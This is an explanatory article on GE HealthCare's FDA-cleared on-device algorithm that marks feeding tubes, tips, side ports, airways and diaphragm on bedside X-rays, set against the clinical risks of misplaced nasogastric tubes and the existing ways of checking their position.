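# GE HealthCare's FDA-cleared AI for finding feeding tubes on bedside X-rays

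## What was cleared, and why feeding tubes are X-rayed

Critical Care Suite 3.0 is a package of image-reading software for hospital X-ray machines. Its maker, the Chicago company GE HealthCare, announced on November 17, 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for sale. The new part is an algorithm for enteric tubes, the feeding tubes that pass through the nose or mouth into the stomach or small bowel. On a copy of the chest or abdominal X-ray, the software marks the tube, its tip and, if it has one, its side port, an opening in the tube's wall above the tip. It also marks the airways and the diaphragm. The software runs on the mobile X-ray machine itself, a wheeled unit that staff bring to the patient's bed. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite 3.0 Software* (2026), it needs no internet or cloud connection. The feeding-tube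 algorithm is the software's first to cover children as well as adults.

The algorithm is a neural network, a program that is trained on example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. GE HealthCare intends it for radiologists and for licensed staff trained to place these tubes or judge their position, according to the file that the FDA (2026) published with its decision. Bedside staff see the algorithm's marks on the X-ray machine as soon as it has taken the image, and the radiologist gets them once the image reaches the hospital's archive. The output includes no measurements and no judgement about whether feeding is safe.

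The November news reported a decision that the FDA had made in April. The agency's database record, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the application arrived on October 30, 2025 and was decided on April 14, 2026. (A 510(k) clearance allows a company to market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.) The record lists the product as "Critical Care Suite with Enteric Tube Positioning AI Algorithm", without the version number 3.0. Zenopa's *GE HealthCare Lands FDA Clearance for On-Device Feeding Tube AI* (2026) gives the April file's number, K253502, for version 3.0. Zenopa is a recruitment firm and a weak source for a regulatory fact, but the match is supported by the 99.2% sensitivity that Murphy (2026), in *FDA clears GE HealthCare's imaging-AI feeding tube detection software*, reports from the company, which also appears in the April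 file. No later clearance under the 3.0 name has surfaced.

Sensitivity is the share of images containing a target in which the software finds it. Specificity is the share of images without the target in which the software correctly reports none. If 100 X-rays show a feeding tube and another 100 do not, software that marks a tube on 97 of the first group and 4 of the second has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. Neither number means much alone, since software that marked a tube on every image would have 100% sensitivity but be useless. Both also depend on what the target is. For GE HealthCare's 99.2%, the target is a feeding tube in any position, so finding a tube in the lung counts the same as finding one in the stomach.

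GE HealthCare has had clearance for software under this name since 2019. The University of California, San Francisco helped to build the first version. Its article *FDA Clears GE Healthcare's Critical Care Suite Chest X-ray AI* (2019) describes software that searches chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a type of collapsed lung. GE HealthCare (2021) then announced version 2.0, which had an algorithm for endotracheal tubes, the breathing tubes that doctors place in the windpipe. In its headline for version 3.0, carried by Targeted News Service, the company claims the "first on-device AI for feeding tube detection" in X-ray imaging. That claim depends largely on the words "on-device", because a British company, Bering, already had UK approval for software that detects misplaced nasogastric tubes on chest X-rays.

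### From the nose to the stomach

A nasogastric tube is an enteric tube that enters by the nose and ends in the stomach. Patients get one when they cannot swallow safely, or when a breathing tube keeps them from eating. The nasogastric tube carries food and drugs into the stomach, and staff can use it to draw stomach contents out. In *Pilot Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Nasogastric Tube Verification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the tube passing through the nostril, past the back of the nose and down the oesophagus into the stomach, where it should ideally lie about 10 cm beyond the junction with the oesophagus.

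The person inserting a feeding tube usually cannot see where it is going. At the bottom of the throat, the tube has to enter the oesophagus and not the windpipe, which opens just in front of it. Modern feeding tubes are soft and flexible, so staff commonly stiffen them with a wire during insertion. The wire makes the tube easier to push and to see on an X-ray, but it sometimes steers the tube into the airways (Takwoingi 2009, *Inadvertent insertion of a nasogastric tube into both main bronchi*).

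Many of the people who need feeding tubes cannot cough or complain if one enters the airway. The case report *Tension Pneumothorax and Subcutaneous Emphysema Complicating Insertion of Nasogastric Tube* describes a critically ill patient with reduced consciousness and a breathing tube. Those conditions weaken swallowing and the reflexes that guard the airway, and they leave the patient unable to report breathlessness or chest discomfort. Being awake is no guarantee of correct placement, since Takwoingi's patient was awake when the tube went into both main bronchi.

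An X-ray can show whether a feeding tube is in the oesophagus or the windpipe because the two routes separate lower in the chest. In the upper chest they overlap on a frontal image, so a tube looks much the same in either. The first landmark is the carina, where the windpipe divides into the left and right main bronchi. A tube in the oesophagus continues straight past the carina near the midline, while a tube in the windpipe can only continue into one of the bronchi. The second landmark is the diaphragm, the dome of muscle between the chest and the abdomen. A correctly placed tube passes the diaphragm, then bends to the patient's left and ends in the stomach.

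This description of a normal path comes from *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Microsoft and several British hospitals and universities, watched intensive care staff at University College London Hospitals (UCLH) and interviewed 15 staff there and in other departments. Doctors at UCLH answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about these landmarks before they permit feeding without a radiologist's report. GE HealthCare's software marks the same structures, so a doctor could use its markings to answer questions like these, but the software doesn't answer them itself.

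Breathing tubes are simpler to check. GE says a properly placed one stops between 3 and 7 cm above the carina, so the algorithm in version 2.0 reports the distance from tip to carina. A single distance isn't enough for a feeding tube, because its whole course matters. The tube can coil up halfway down the oesophagus, kink, or stop a little short of the stomach. These problems are less dangerous than a tube in the lung, but each needs correcting before anyone uses the tube. Park and colleagues warn that feeding through a coiled tube carries a high risk of aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection that develops when food or stomach contents get into the airways.

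Feed leaves a tube through every opening, so when a tube has a side port, a tip in the stomach does not guarantee that all the feed arrives there. For example, if the side port is 5 cm above the tip (an illustrative distance) and the tip is 3 cm inside the stomach, the side port is still 2 cm up in the oesophagus, and some of the feed runs out there. That feed can rise into the throat and spill into the windpipe. Pushing the tube further in fixes this, and the 10 cm that Park and colleagues give as ideal would put both openings in this example well inside the stomach. Someone who looks only for the tip will miss the problem, which is a good reason for software to mark the two openings separately. Some tubes have no side port, and for those it is enough to find the tip.

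### What a misplaced tube does, and how often

The worst outcome is feed in the lung. *Nasogastric/nasoenteric tube-related adverse events*, a review, describes the case of an 85-year-old man whose tube staff checked by listening through a stethoscope and looking at the yellowish fluid that came up it. Both signs seemed fine, and staff gave him 1,000 mL of feed. He became short of breath, with chest pain and falling oxygen, and an X-ray then showed the tube in his right main bronchus. After staff drained the liquid and removed the tube, he developed a pneumothorax and needed a chest drain.

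A feeding tube can puncture the lung even before any feeding begins, causing a pneumothorax, in which air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall and lets the lung collapse. *Using Video-Assisted Laryngoscope (GlideScope®) to Insert a Nasogastric Tube* (AlHafidh, Enriquez and colleagues, 2020) describes an 85-year-old woman with advanced dementia who could not speak. A resident doctor inserted the tube blind, and it entered her left lung. A bedside X-ray then showed the misplaced tube and air around the lung. An X-ray taken after insertion prevents feeding into the lung, but it and any software that reads it come too late to prevent the puncture.

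Even removing a misplaced tube can be dangerous. *Deadly pressure pneumothorax after withdrawal of misplaced feeding tube* describes a patient who died of a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, after staff removed a tube from the airway. In very rare cases, feed also reaches the space around the lung and causes an empyema, a collection of pus. *Fistulous empyema due to bronchopulmonary laceration with a misintubated nasogastric tube* counts 11 patients who developed one because of a misplaced tube, four of whom died. England's National Health Service classes feeding through a tube in the lung as a "Never Event", a serious incident that existing safeguards should always prevent.

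Drawing on earlier literature, Park and colleagues put bronchial misplacement at 2–4% of insertions. That range fits the studies that counted cases. Rassias and colleagues prospectively followed 740 insertions in intensive care patients, of which 2% went into the airways and 0.3% ended in death. At a large US referral hospital, X-rays showed 3.2% of tubes in the lower airways; 1.2% of the procedures led to a pneumothorax and 0.5% to fatal complications. Thieme and colleagues cite a rate of up to 3%, with complications in up to 40% of those cases.

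*Electromagnetic Sensor-Guided Enteral Access Systems*, a literature review, provides a larger sample for pneumothorax alone by combining seven studies of blind placement. There were 47 pneumothoraces in 9,770 patients, or 0.48%. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 0.21% to 1.3%, so the US hospital's 1.2% is near the top of the range.

The misplacement rate therefore seems accurate to within a factor of about two. The death rates are much less certain, because 0.3% of 740 insertions is only two patients. They also seem too high to apply nationally. Thieme and colleagues give a figure of about 1 million nasogastric tubes a year for the UK, while *Deadly pressure pneumothorax after withdrawal of misplaced feeding tube* gives "more than 271,000". At death rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, those totals would mean somewhere between 800 and 5,000 deaths a year in one country. The UCLH staff estimated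 that two tubes went into the lung over a six-week period in intensive care. They said such errors were nearly always caught before feeding, and most of them had come across an actual Never Event only once or twice. The published series probably involved riskier patients or tubes than average.

These totals may be unreliable. Besides the UK figure, Thieme and colleagues cite 10 million tubes a year for Europe and 1.2 million for the United States. The US figure seems low compared with the UK one, given that the US has about five times as many people. For intensive care, Imaging Technology News cites research estimating that 80% of patients are fed through a tube in the nose.

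Some feeding tubes are unsafe to use even though they are not in the lung. Park and colleagues collected 135 consecutive X-rays of patients with nasogastric tubes at a South Korean hospital. A radiologist and a lung specialist, reading separately, agreed that only 7 of the X-rays, about 5%, showed a tube that was unsafe for feeding.

### In bed, then in a queue

Most intensive care patients are too unstable to move to the imaging department, so staff X-ray them at the bedside. GE HealthCare gives this as its reason for putting the algorithm on its AMX Navigate mobile machine first, and states in the FDA file that images for tube placement come "almost exclusively" from mobile systems. But practice varies, and at UCLH porters usually wheel stroke patients, many of whom also need feeding tubes, to the imaging department.

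Thieme and colleagues followed the procedure at UCLH from start to finish. When a quicker test on fluid from the tube is inconclusive, as it is most of the time in intensive care, a doctor orders an X-ray and pages the radiographer on call. The radiographer ranks the request against other work, brings the machine, puts a plate behind the patient's back and takes the image from the front. The image appears immediately on the machine's screen, where the doctor typically looks at it.

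UCLH does not accept a spoken assessment from that first look as grounds for feeding. It requires a written decision, which the doctor can write only once the image is in PACS, the hospital system that stores images and shows them to radiologists. To get it there, the radiographer has to plug the machine into the hospital network, which can take a while if there are several more patients to X-ray first. GE HealthCare's marks appear before then, on the machine's screen. A hospital with similar rules could use them to spot a misplaced tube sooner, while the radiographer is still at the bedside, but not to start feeding sooner.

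Once in PACS, the image joins a queue for a formal report. UCLH aims to report X-rays of acutely ill patients within 12 hours, but the actual wait can exceed seven days. The report then comes too late for a feeding decision, and the intensive care doctors told Thieme and colleagues that they read the image themselves and neither wait for the report nor check it. In the United States, UCSF wrote in 2019 that an X-ray marked as urgent could wait up to eight hours for a radiologist, which is less extreme but still long for an urgent examination. GE HealthCare also used this figure to promote version 2.0, but it is a maximum and a poor guide to the typical wait.

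Park and colleagues measured the delay at the Korean hospital, where ward physicians rather than radiologists confirm the tube. On average, 31.5 minutes passed between insertion and X-ray, and another 75.6 minutes between the X-ray and the physician's confirmation. In 13 of the 135 cases, confirmation took more than two hours. Earlier studies they cite reported longer delays. In one, checking by X-ray delayed use of the tube by two hours or more in 51% of patients, and in another the mean time to confirmation was 220 minutes.

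Almost all of the 75.6 minutes is the wait for a busy physician to open the image. With a neural network's help, the two specialists in the Korean study needed only 1 to 1.5 seconds to read each image under controlled conditions. Software that speeds up reading doesn't shorten that wait unless it also changes who looks at the image, or when. The UCLH staff also complained far more about delay than about difficult images. One junior doctor described paging a radiographer at 7:15 in the morning, 15 minutes before the end of the shift, and agreeing that the day team could take the X-ray.

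Meanwhile the patient goes without food, and the review of electromagnetic systems concludes that early tube feeding appears to lower mortality in acutely ill patients. Delay also puts pressure on the doctors who have to confirm the tube's position. Senior doctors at UCLH said tube checks were among the easiest X-rays to read. Junior doctors were less sure and liked to ask a colleague, which is harder at night. One junior doctor said a Never Event could happen when the registrar is busy with an emergency elsewhere on the unit and a tired doctor with nobody to ask confirms the tube just to get it done.

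## How tube position is confirmed without AI

### Testing the fluid

British staff try a quick acidity test on fluid from the tube before turning to an X-ray. A nurse draws a little fluid up the tube with a syringe, wets a pH strip with it and compares the strip's colour with a chart on the container. A lower pH means more acid. According to *Nasogastric Tube Feeding in Older Patients*, stomach fluid usually has a pH of 1 to 5 and fluid from the airways a pH above 7. In England, staff may feed the patient through the tube if the reading is 5.5 or below, according to HSSIB's *Placement of nasogastric tubes*, a 2020 report from England's health safety investigators. If the reading is higher, or no fluid comes up, the patient needs an X-ray.

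A positive result on this test indicates that the tube is in the stomach. Low sensitivity means that correctly placed tubes fail the test, which leads to extra X-rays and delays feeding. Low specificity is more dangerous because misplaced tubes pass, and staff may then deliver feed into the lung.

pH tests often fail to confirm tubes that are in the stomach. In *Development and validation of ester impregnated pH strips*, Ni, Adam and colleagues (2021) tested fluid from 376 patients in ten English hospital trusts, all with the tube in the stomach. Standard strips gave a reading of 5.5 or below in only 49.2% of them. Drugs and food are the likely reasons, as 88% of the patients were taking acid-suppressing medication and 84% had not been fasting. Temblett and George (2013), in *pH testing to confirm nasogastric tube position on the ICU*, had similar results in a Swansea intensive care unit,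 where 53% of routine readings were 6 or higher although the tube was in the stomach. *Nasogastric Tube Feeding in Older Patients* estimates that the first attempt yields no fluid to test in almost 45% of patients.

Other studies report better results for the test. Ni and colleagues cite one with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 79%, and the review of older patients gives 89% and 87%. The specificity figures are less reliable because misplaced tubes are rare and most studies include few of them. *Use of pH reagent strips to verify gastric tube placement in newborns* reports a specificity of 50% from 162 babies. Its percentages imply that only two of those babies had a misplaced tube and that the test detected one of them.

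An acid reading does not show where the fluid came from. A tube in the lung could draw up acid if the patient has inhaled stomach contents, although HSSIB found no firm evidence of this happening. Acid also washes up into the oesophagus, so the test is a poor way to tell a tube that stops there from one in the stomach. Flushing the tube with water before the test can also give a falsely reassuring reading, and two patients in England died after staff did this. In a simulation that HSSIB cites, people misread about 11% of test strips.

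In HSSIB's main case, a pH test failed to reveal that a feeding tube was in a patient's lung. In December 2018 Fabian, a 26-year-old cyclist with a head injury, pulled out his feeding tube in intensive care. A senior nurse put in a new one and got a pH reading of 3.0, so feeding restarted, but the tube was in his left lung. About 1,450 mL of feed entered his lungs before staff stopped it. He recovered enough to go home in January. The unit kept two makes of pH strip in the same basket, with different colour scales, and neutral fluid on the old strip looked like a pH of 2 to 2.5 on the new chart. The investigators considered such a mix-up possible but could not prove it.

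The test's big advantage over an X-ray is that nurses can repeat it. Tubes can move after a correct insertion, so British guidance recommends a new check before each feed and each dose of medicine, and at least once a day, which is too often to X-ray a patient.

### Sound, breath and ultrasound

In the older "whoosh test", staff quickly inject air into the tube and listen with a stethoscope over the upper abdomen for the sound of it entering the stomach. But air leaving a tube in the lung or oesophagus can sound much the same, because sound carries through the chest. *Nasogastric tube insertion length measurement and tip verification in adults* (Boeykens, Holvoet and Duysburgh, 2023) concludes that staff should never use the test. It cites a review of published cases in children, in which the test missed the misplaced tube all seven times staff relied on it. Doctors tend to publish failures,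 so these cases don't give an error rate, but they show that the test can't rule out a tube in the lung.

The UK's patient safety agency told hospitals to stop using the whoosh test in 2005. In the United States, the nutrition society ASPEN advised in 2018 against relying on it alone for children, but the Children's Hospital Association's *Risk Review* reports that the practice continues.

Exhaled air contains much more carbon dioxide than the stomach normally does, so a carbon dioxide detector attached to the tube can show that the tube has entered the airway. Some detectors change colour, and others, called capnographs, give a continuous reading. Staff can test when the tube is about 30 cm in and, if they detect carbon dioxide, pull it back before it goes deep enough to puncture the lung. Boeykens and colleagues rate the method as useful for detecting a tube in the airway, but they describe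 the evidence as low or very low in certainty and mention false alarms. A tube that gives no carbon dioxide could still be coiled in the oesophagus, so staff need another check at the end.

Bedside ultrasound can show the tube in the neck and stomach without radiation. Boeykens and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 14 studies and 1,812 patients that found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. If 30 of 1,000 tubes were misplaced, roughly the rate in the larger studies, ultrasound would confirm about 931 of the 970 correctly placed tubes and wrongly pass about three of the 30 misplaced ones. That looks better than the pH test, but the analysis found too little evidence to recommend ultrasound for detecting misplaced tubes. Ultrasound also takes two operators and can't follow the tube's whole path, and obesity or bowel gas can hide the stomach.

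### Guided insertion and the FDA's warnings

Guidance systems are meant to prevent misplacement by showing staff where the tube is going. The best known, Cortrak, uses an electromagnetic sensing device to draw the tube's path on a screen during insertion. In a study of 6,290 placements, cited by Boeykens and colleagues, staff saw the tube heading into the lung and corrected it 68 times (about 1%).

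The main weakness of electromagnetic guidance is that staff can misread the screen. Boeykens and colleagues also describe a review of 54 adverse events with this method between 2006 and 2016, almost all of which involved tubes placed in the lung. In 89% of the recorded tracings the reviewers examined, staff had failed to recognise the problem. Even at the centres with the lowest complication rates, new operators need 50 to 75 supervised insertions.

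Another type of system has a tiny camera in the tip of the tube. Boeykens and colleagues report that trained staff could always tell the windpipe, oesophagus and stomach apart in its pictures. This tube costs more, and conscious patients may not tolerate the camera passing through the nose.

The FDA has issued at least two warnings about guided placement. *FDA Warns Doctors of Collapsed Lungs and Deaths* (Brennan, 2018) describes the letter the agency sent to health care providers in January 2018. Between January 2012 and July 2017, the FDA received 51 reports of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with the Cortrak 2 system, including 11 deaths, and one non-fatal report with a camera system, the Kangaroo tube with IRIS technology. The agency could not establish in every case that the lung injury had caused the death. It warned that guidance does not eliminate the risk of pneumothorax. The reports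 can't be used to compare the two systems because the letter doesn't give the number of insertions for either.

The second warning was a recall. FDA's *Avanos Medical Recalls Cortrak 2 Enteral Access System* (2022) covers 629 devices in the United States and puts it in Class I, the most serious category. The manufacturer, Avanos Medical, had counted 60 injuries and 23 deaths related to misplaced tubes since 2015. Despite the word "recall", hospitals did not have to send anything back. Avanos asked them to:

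- confirm each tube's position according to their own policies,
- attach the notice to the operator's manual,
- return a form acknowledging the notice.

Avanos also promised new labelling that would include the confirmation step. The 2019 clearance, as reproduced by Innolitics (2019), had allowed staff to use Cortrak 2 itself to confirm a tube's position before feeding. NHS England had warned against this in December 2013, after two patients died when staff used an electromagnetic device in place of a pH test or X-ray.

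In *Intrapulmonary Feeding Tube Placements While Using an Electromagnetic Placement Device*, Metheny, Taylor and Meert (2023) reviewed reports to the FDA from 2019 through 2021 and found that tubes had continued to enter the lung under electromagnetic guidance. FDA's *Medical Device Recalls and Early Alerts* (2026) lists no notice about a feeding-tube guidance system from August 2025 to early November 2026.

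### Reading the X-ray

A properly taken and properly read X-ray is the most accurate check. Studies of the other methods commonly use it as the standard, so a simple accuracy figure for X-ray itself is hard to find. In *Confirmation of safe nasogastric tube placement*, the Royal College of Radiologists asks radiographers to centre a tube-check X-ray lower than an ordinary chest X-ray, so that it shows the bottom of both halves of the diaphragm. The doctor's request must therefore state that the X-ray is to check a feeding tube.

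English guidance then requires the reader to apply "four criteria", which amount to four questions in order from top to bottom:

1. Does the tube follow the path of the oesophagus, down the middle of the chest?
2. Does it cut the carina in half, without turning into either bronchus?
3. Does it cross the diaphragm in the midline?
4. Is the tip below the left side of the diaphragm?

All four answers have to be yes. For the last question, Boeykens and colleagues consider a tip 10 cm below the left diaphragm safer than one only just inside the stomach.

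In a hypothetical safe case, the tube comes down the centre of the chest and continues straight across the carina, with a bronchus branching off on each side. It is still near the midline when it reaches the diaphragm. Below that it bends to the patient's left, and the tip lies 10 cm under the left diaphragm. The whole tube is visible from the neck to the tip, so the doctor records that it is safe to feed.

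Fabian's X-ray shows an unsafe placement. His tube left the midline at the carina, went down the left main bronchus and ended deep in the left lung, without ever crossing the diaphragm into the stomach. It failed the second question, so a reader who applied the rule would have stopped at the carina.

The order matters because the tip's apparent position can be misleading. The lungs reach down behind the dome of the diaphragm, so on a frontal image a tube deep in the left lung can appear to end below the diaphragm. Someone who looks only at the tip could then answer yes to the fourth question and start feeding. Patient Safety Learning's *Nasogastric tube (NGT) placement checks before first use in critical care settings* (2020) warns that relying on the tip alone can be fatal. It adds that the dense, cloudy lungs of some COVID-19 patients make the image harder to read.

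Two doctors looked at X-rays of Fabian's chest and missed the tube. The first X-ray was taken about 19 hours after the insertion and the second about 12 hours later. Neither doctor had ordered the X-ray to check the tube, and neither knew that a nurse had replaced it. One was looking for an infection and the other for a collapsed lung, and both felt rushed. The image also showed several other tubes and lines, and clouding from what looked like pneumonia reduced the contrast. "You see what your mind wants to see", the first doctor told HSSIB. A consultant new to the case spotted the tube on the second image the following morning.

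The error happened even though both doctors had completed the hospital's e-learning on tube checks. But training is often missing. Another English trust examined its practice in 2016 and found that 90% of the doctors and advanced nurse practitioners who confirmed tubes by X-ray had received no specific training.

### Never Events and their causes

England has better public data on these errors than most countries because its hospitals report feeding through a tube in the lung as a Never Event. The July 2016 alert in NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert Stage 2 NG tube resource set* (2019) reported 95 cases between September 2011 and March 2016. Thirty-two of the patients later died, although many were already critically ill and the tube was not always clearly the cause. Misread X-rays were the most common error. According to HSSIB, 23 of the 95 cases involved pH tests, and in up to 15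 of those the reading may have been in the safe range while the tube was in the airway.

The NHS used more than 3 million of these tubes over the same period, so the reported rate was about one in 32,000. If 2% of the tubes entered the airways, as in the intensive care study by Rassias and colleagues, that would be 60,000 tubes, and staff would have reported feeding through only about one in 630 of them. The rate is probably this low partly because the checks catch misplaced tubes and partly because hospitals fail to report cases. The 2% figure may also be too high for patients outside intensive care.

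Reports have fallen since then. HSSIB lists 40 cases in the year to March 2016, 26 and 22 in the next two years, and a provisional 29 in the year to March 2019. For the year to March 2026, the latest full year, NHS England (2026) gives a provisional total of 16:

| Cause recorded | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misread X-ray, with no sign that staff used the four criteria | 8 |
| Placement checks not described, or not clearly described | 6 |
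| Apparently misleading pH result | 2 |

The second row, with six cases, comes closest to a count of skipped checks. Six is a maximum, because in some of these cases staff may have checked the tube and the report left this out. The newest count, also from NHS England (2026), covers April to June 2026 and lists three cases, two from misread X-rays and one from a misleading pH result.

Misread X-rays have long accounted for a similar share of these incidents. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes 12 of 21 deaths from misplaced tubes in the UK between September 2005 and March 2010 to them. The numbers are too small for the difference between 12 of 21 and 8 of 16 to be meaningful, but they suggest that about half of these incidents are of a kind that better reading of X-rays could prevent. Software for reading X-rays would do little about the rest unless it also led staff to X-ray more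 patients.

HSSIB disputes that existing safeguards can always prevent these cases, because nothing physically stops someone from feeding through a tube in the lung. Every safeguard depends on a person doing a check and reading the result correctly. NHS England is looking at alternatives to the whole Never Events system, after a consultation whose outcome it published in September 2025.

American figures are less complete. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found 44 reports in the state of small-bore feeding tubes misplaced in the lung between January 2011 and October 2013. That count includes misplacements that staff caught before feeding, so it isn't comparable with the English figure.

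### Acid first or X-ray first

British and American guidance differs on which check should come first, with the UK putting the pH test first. The guideline from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatment, updated in 2017, calls for pH paper after placement and before each use, "with X-ray if necessary". The Royal College of Radiologists also treats X-ray as a second-line test. According to AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, American guidelines favour an X-ray first in adults, while European and Australian ones favour pH.

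American practice differs for children, who generally do not get an X-ray after each placement. For those without high-risk conditions, the Children's Hospital Association lists pH testing, electromagnetic imaging, ultrasound and carbon dioxide detection as options.

The main reasons to test pH first are to reduce cost, delay and radiation. If the test passes even half of the correctly placed tubes, half of those patients avoid an X-ray, the step where most of the fatal errors in the UK have occurred. The reasons to X-ray first are that only an image shows the tube's course and that the pH test can pass a tube in the lung, as it did with Fabian. HSSIB cites a 2019 review of guidelines that generally supported X-rays for high-risk patients, such as the critically ill and people with reduced consciousness or a weak gag reflex.

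British and American practice differ less in intensive care than on ordinary wards. Many intensive care patients take acid-suppressing drugs and receive continuous feed, so the pH test often fails and British staff end up ordering an X-ray anyway. An American hospital that follows its national guidelines will X-ray every adult with a new feeding tube, including those on ordinary wards, and so will have many more images for staff or software to read.

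## From X-ray exposure to marked image

The first machine to run GE HealthCare's feeding-tube algorithm is the AMX Navigate, a mobile X-ray system that the company launched in 2021. At the bedside, the radiographer scans a barcode to match the patient to the list of booked examinations, and the machine selects the settings. GE HealthCare says the machine processes an image in under ten seconds. With one touch, the radiographer can also have the image reprocessed to make tubes and lines stand out, but the viewer still has to find them.

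### On the machine's screen

The feeding-tube algorithm does the finding. It works on frontal X-rays of the chest or abdomen, the ordinary view from the front or back. The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its decision describes these steps:

1. The algorithm decides whether the image shows a feeding tube that entered by the nose or mouth.
2. If it finds one, it highlights the tube and locates the tip and, if there is one, the side port.
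3. It then highlights the airways (the carina and the two main bronchi) and the diaphragm.

The marks appear on the machine's screen as an overlay on a copy of the X-ray as soon as the machine has taken the image. The summary gives no exact time. For the older breathing-tube algorithm, GE HealthCare's brochure *Critical Care Suite 2.1* advertises a result within seconds.

If the algorithm marks no tube, staff can't tell from the overlay alone whether it has missed one. A nurse who has just inserted a tube knows there should be one, so a missing mark is a reason to check the image more closely. The tube may have coiled in the throat, above the top edge of the X-ray. It may also be faint, since some feeding tubes lack the radiopaque line, a stripe that shows up on X-rays.

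The radiographer is always at the screen but may not have the training in feeding tubes that GE HealthCare expects of users. GE HealthCare's brochure shows the breathing-tube algorithm's result going to the "technologist", the American word for a radiographer. For a feeding tube, a result within seconds is of little use unless a trained doctor or nurse is at the bedside or close enough for the radiographer to call over.

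### In the hospital archive

The radiologist gets the result later, when the machine sends it to PACS in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The result includes the marked copy of the X-ray, which PACS stores as a separate image, and a DICOM tag, a labelled field in the file that other hospital software can read.

In version 2.1, the machine also sends the original, unmarked X-ray. Version 3.0 presumably does the same, because a professional still has to review the original. A radiologist can read the unmarked image first and use the marked one as a check.

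Other doctors can open the marked copy too, since any system that receives DICOM images can display it, according to the FDA summary. In hospitals where ward or intensive care doctors interpret feeding-tube X-rays themselves, many would probably first see the marks in PACS, well after the radiographer has left.

The tag records only whether the algorithm detected a feeding tube in the study, the set of images from one examination. The tag is the same for a tube in the lung as for one in the stomach, so a hospital can't use it to move cases with misplaced tubes up the radiologist's list. GE HealthCare's pneumothorax algorithm, by contrast, sends a flag that can move a suspected collapsed lung up the list.

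A hospital could still use the tag to move every feeding-tube X-ray up the list. If 3% of the tubes were in the airways, roughly the rate in the larger studies, 97 of every 100 images moved up would show a tube outside the airways. Most of those patients would benefit from an earlier report because they are waiting to be fed, but the dangerous cases would be no easier to find among them.

### No measurement and no verdict

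The FDA summary divides the algorithm's outputs into "visualization" and "quantification", and lists "None" under quantification. Elsewhere it calls the algorithm a "quantification tool", but that phrase also appears in the 2021 file for the breathing-tube algorithm, so it is probably a leftover.

The person looking at the image has to judge whether the tube is safe or misplaced, as the listed outputs don't include that judgement. Murphy also reports that the software should support clinical assessment, not replace the established procedures for confirming a tube's position.

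The other two algorithms in the suite go further:

| Output | Feeding tube | Breathing tube | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | Tube, tip, side port, airways, diaphragm | Tube, tip, carina | Area of the suspected pneumothorax |
| Number or score | None | Distance from tip to carina | Confidence level, shown as a graphic |
| Yes-or-no result | Tube detected or not | Tube detected or not | Pneumothorax detected or not |

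The pneumothorax algorithm comes closest to giving a verdict, because its yes-or-no result concerns the dangerous condition itself. The breathing-tube algorithm doesn't give a verdict either, but the distance it measures leaves the clinician much less to work out. Morton's *AI helps clinicians identify misplaced endotracheal tubes* reproduces an example overlay that shows the tube, its tip, the carina and the distance from the tip to the carina. The clinician compares that distance with the accepted range of 3 to 7 cm, so a distance of 1.5 cm means the tube is too low.

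Innolitics, which hosts a copy of the 2021 file, notes that the algorithm does not correct this number for magnification or for rotation of the patient or tube. X-rays spread out from a point, so anything above the detector plate looks larger than it is. For example, if the X-ray source were 100 cm from the plate and the windpipe were 10 cm above the plate, the image would be magnified by a factor of 100/90, or about 1.11. A tube tip 2.8 cm above the carina, which is slightly too low, would then appear to be 3.1 cm above it and within the range.

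A distance for feeding tubes would have the same problem and be less informative, because a tip 10 cm below the diaphragm on the image is a good sign only if the tube took the right route. A verdict on placement would have to combine the route, the tip and the side port, and account for the type of tube, since some are meant to end in the small bowel rather than the stomach.

Leaving out the verdict has a drawback, though, because doctors do not always seem to use the four criteria in the English guidance. GE HealthCare's software highlights the structures those criteria refer to, but it doesn't ensure that doctors apply them.

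The marks might have helped Fabian, the English cyclist whose doctors twice missed a feeding tube in his left lung on X-rays taken for other reasons. GE HealthCare describes the detection as automatic, so it should also work on X-rays like these. A highlighted line into the left lung would have been harder to overlook than a thin tube among several others. But no alarm would have sounded, so the doctors would still have had to look at the marked copy.

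### Three problem tubes

The following examples are hypothetical and assume that the algorithm marks everything correctly. They show how much a clinician still has to infer.

When a feeding tube has entered the right main bronchus, the highlighted tube runs down the middle of the chest to the carina, then bends to the left of the screen, because a frontal X-ray shows the patient's right side on the left. It follows the highlighted bronchus into the lung, and its tip is marked above the diaphragm. The clinician has to recognise that the tube has followed the airway and that nobody may feed through it. The DICOM tag records only that the algorithm detected a tube.

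Even a correctly placed feeding tube crosses the carina on a frontal image, so an overlap between the highlighted tube and airways isn't enough to show that the tube is misplaced.

The tip's position can be misleading on the overlay, just as it can on a plain X-ray. If the tube is deep in the lung, the tip mark may appear below the diaphragm, and a clinician who compared only the tip and diaphragm marks could think the tube was safely placed.

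When a feeding tube is coiled in the oesophagus, the highlighted tube passes the carina near the midline, as it should, but then loops back on itself. The tip mark is somewhere in the middle of the chest, perhaps higher than the lowest part of the loop. The tube avoids both bronchi but never crosses the diaphragm, so the clinician has to conclude that feed would come out in the oesophagus.

A loop may also be hard to follow on the overlay. Where the tube crosses itself, the highlighted areas merge, and the marks don't show which section of tube leads to the tip. The clinician may have to trace the tube on the unmarked image instead.

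**A tip beyond the edge of the image.** The highlighted tube runs down the midline, crosses the diaphragm and continues to the bottom of the X-ray. There is no mark for the tip, and possibly none for the side port. The clinician has to work out whether the tip is outside the image or in the image but missed by the algorithm. A line that runs to the edge suggests that the tip is outside the image.

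This tube is probably not in the lungs, but its end could be in the stomach, in the small bowel or bent back towards the oesophagus. The usual remedy is another X-ray centred lower. The on-screen result can save time here because the radiographer and the machine are still at the bedside.

Quality Care Suite, GE HealthCare's companion package for the AMX Navigate, checks images for errors before they go to PACS. It can turn an image upright and warns the radiographer if the body part in the image doesn't match the chosen settings. According to GE HealthCare's *Critical Care Suite on-device AI*, it also detects when a frontal chest X-ray has cut off part of a lung.

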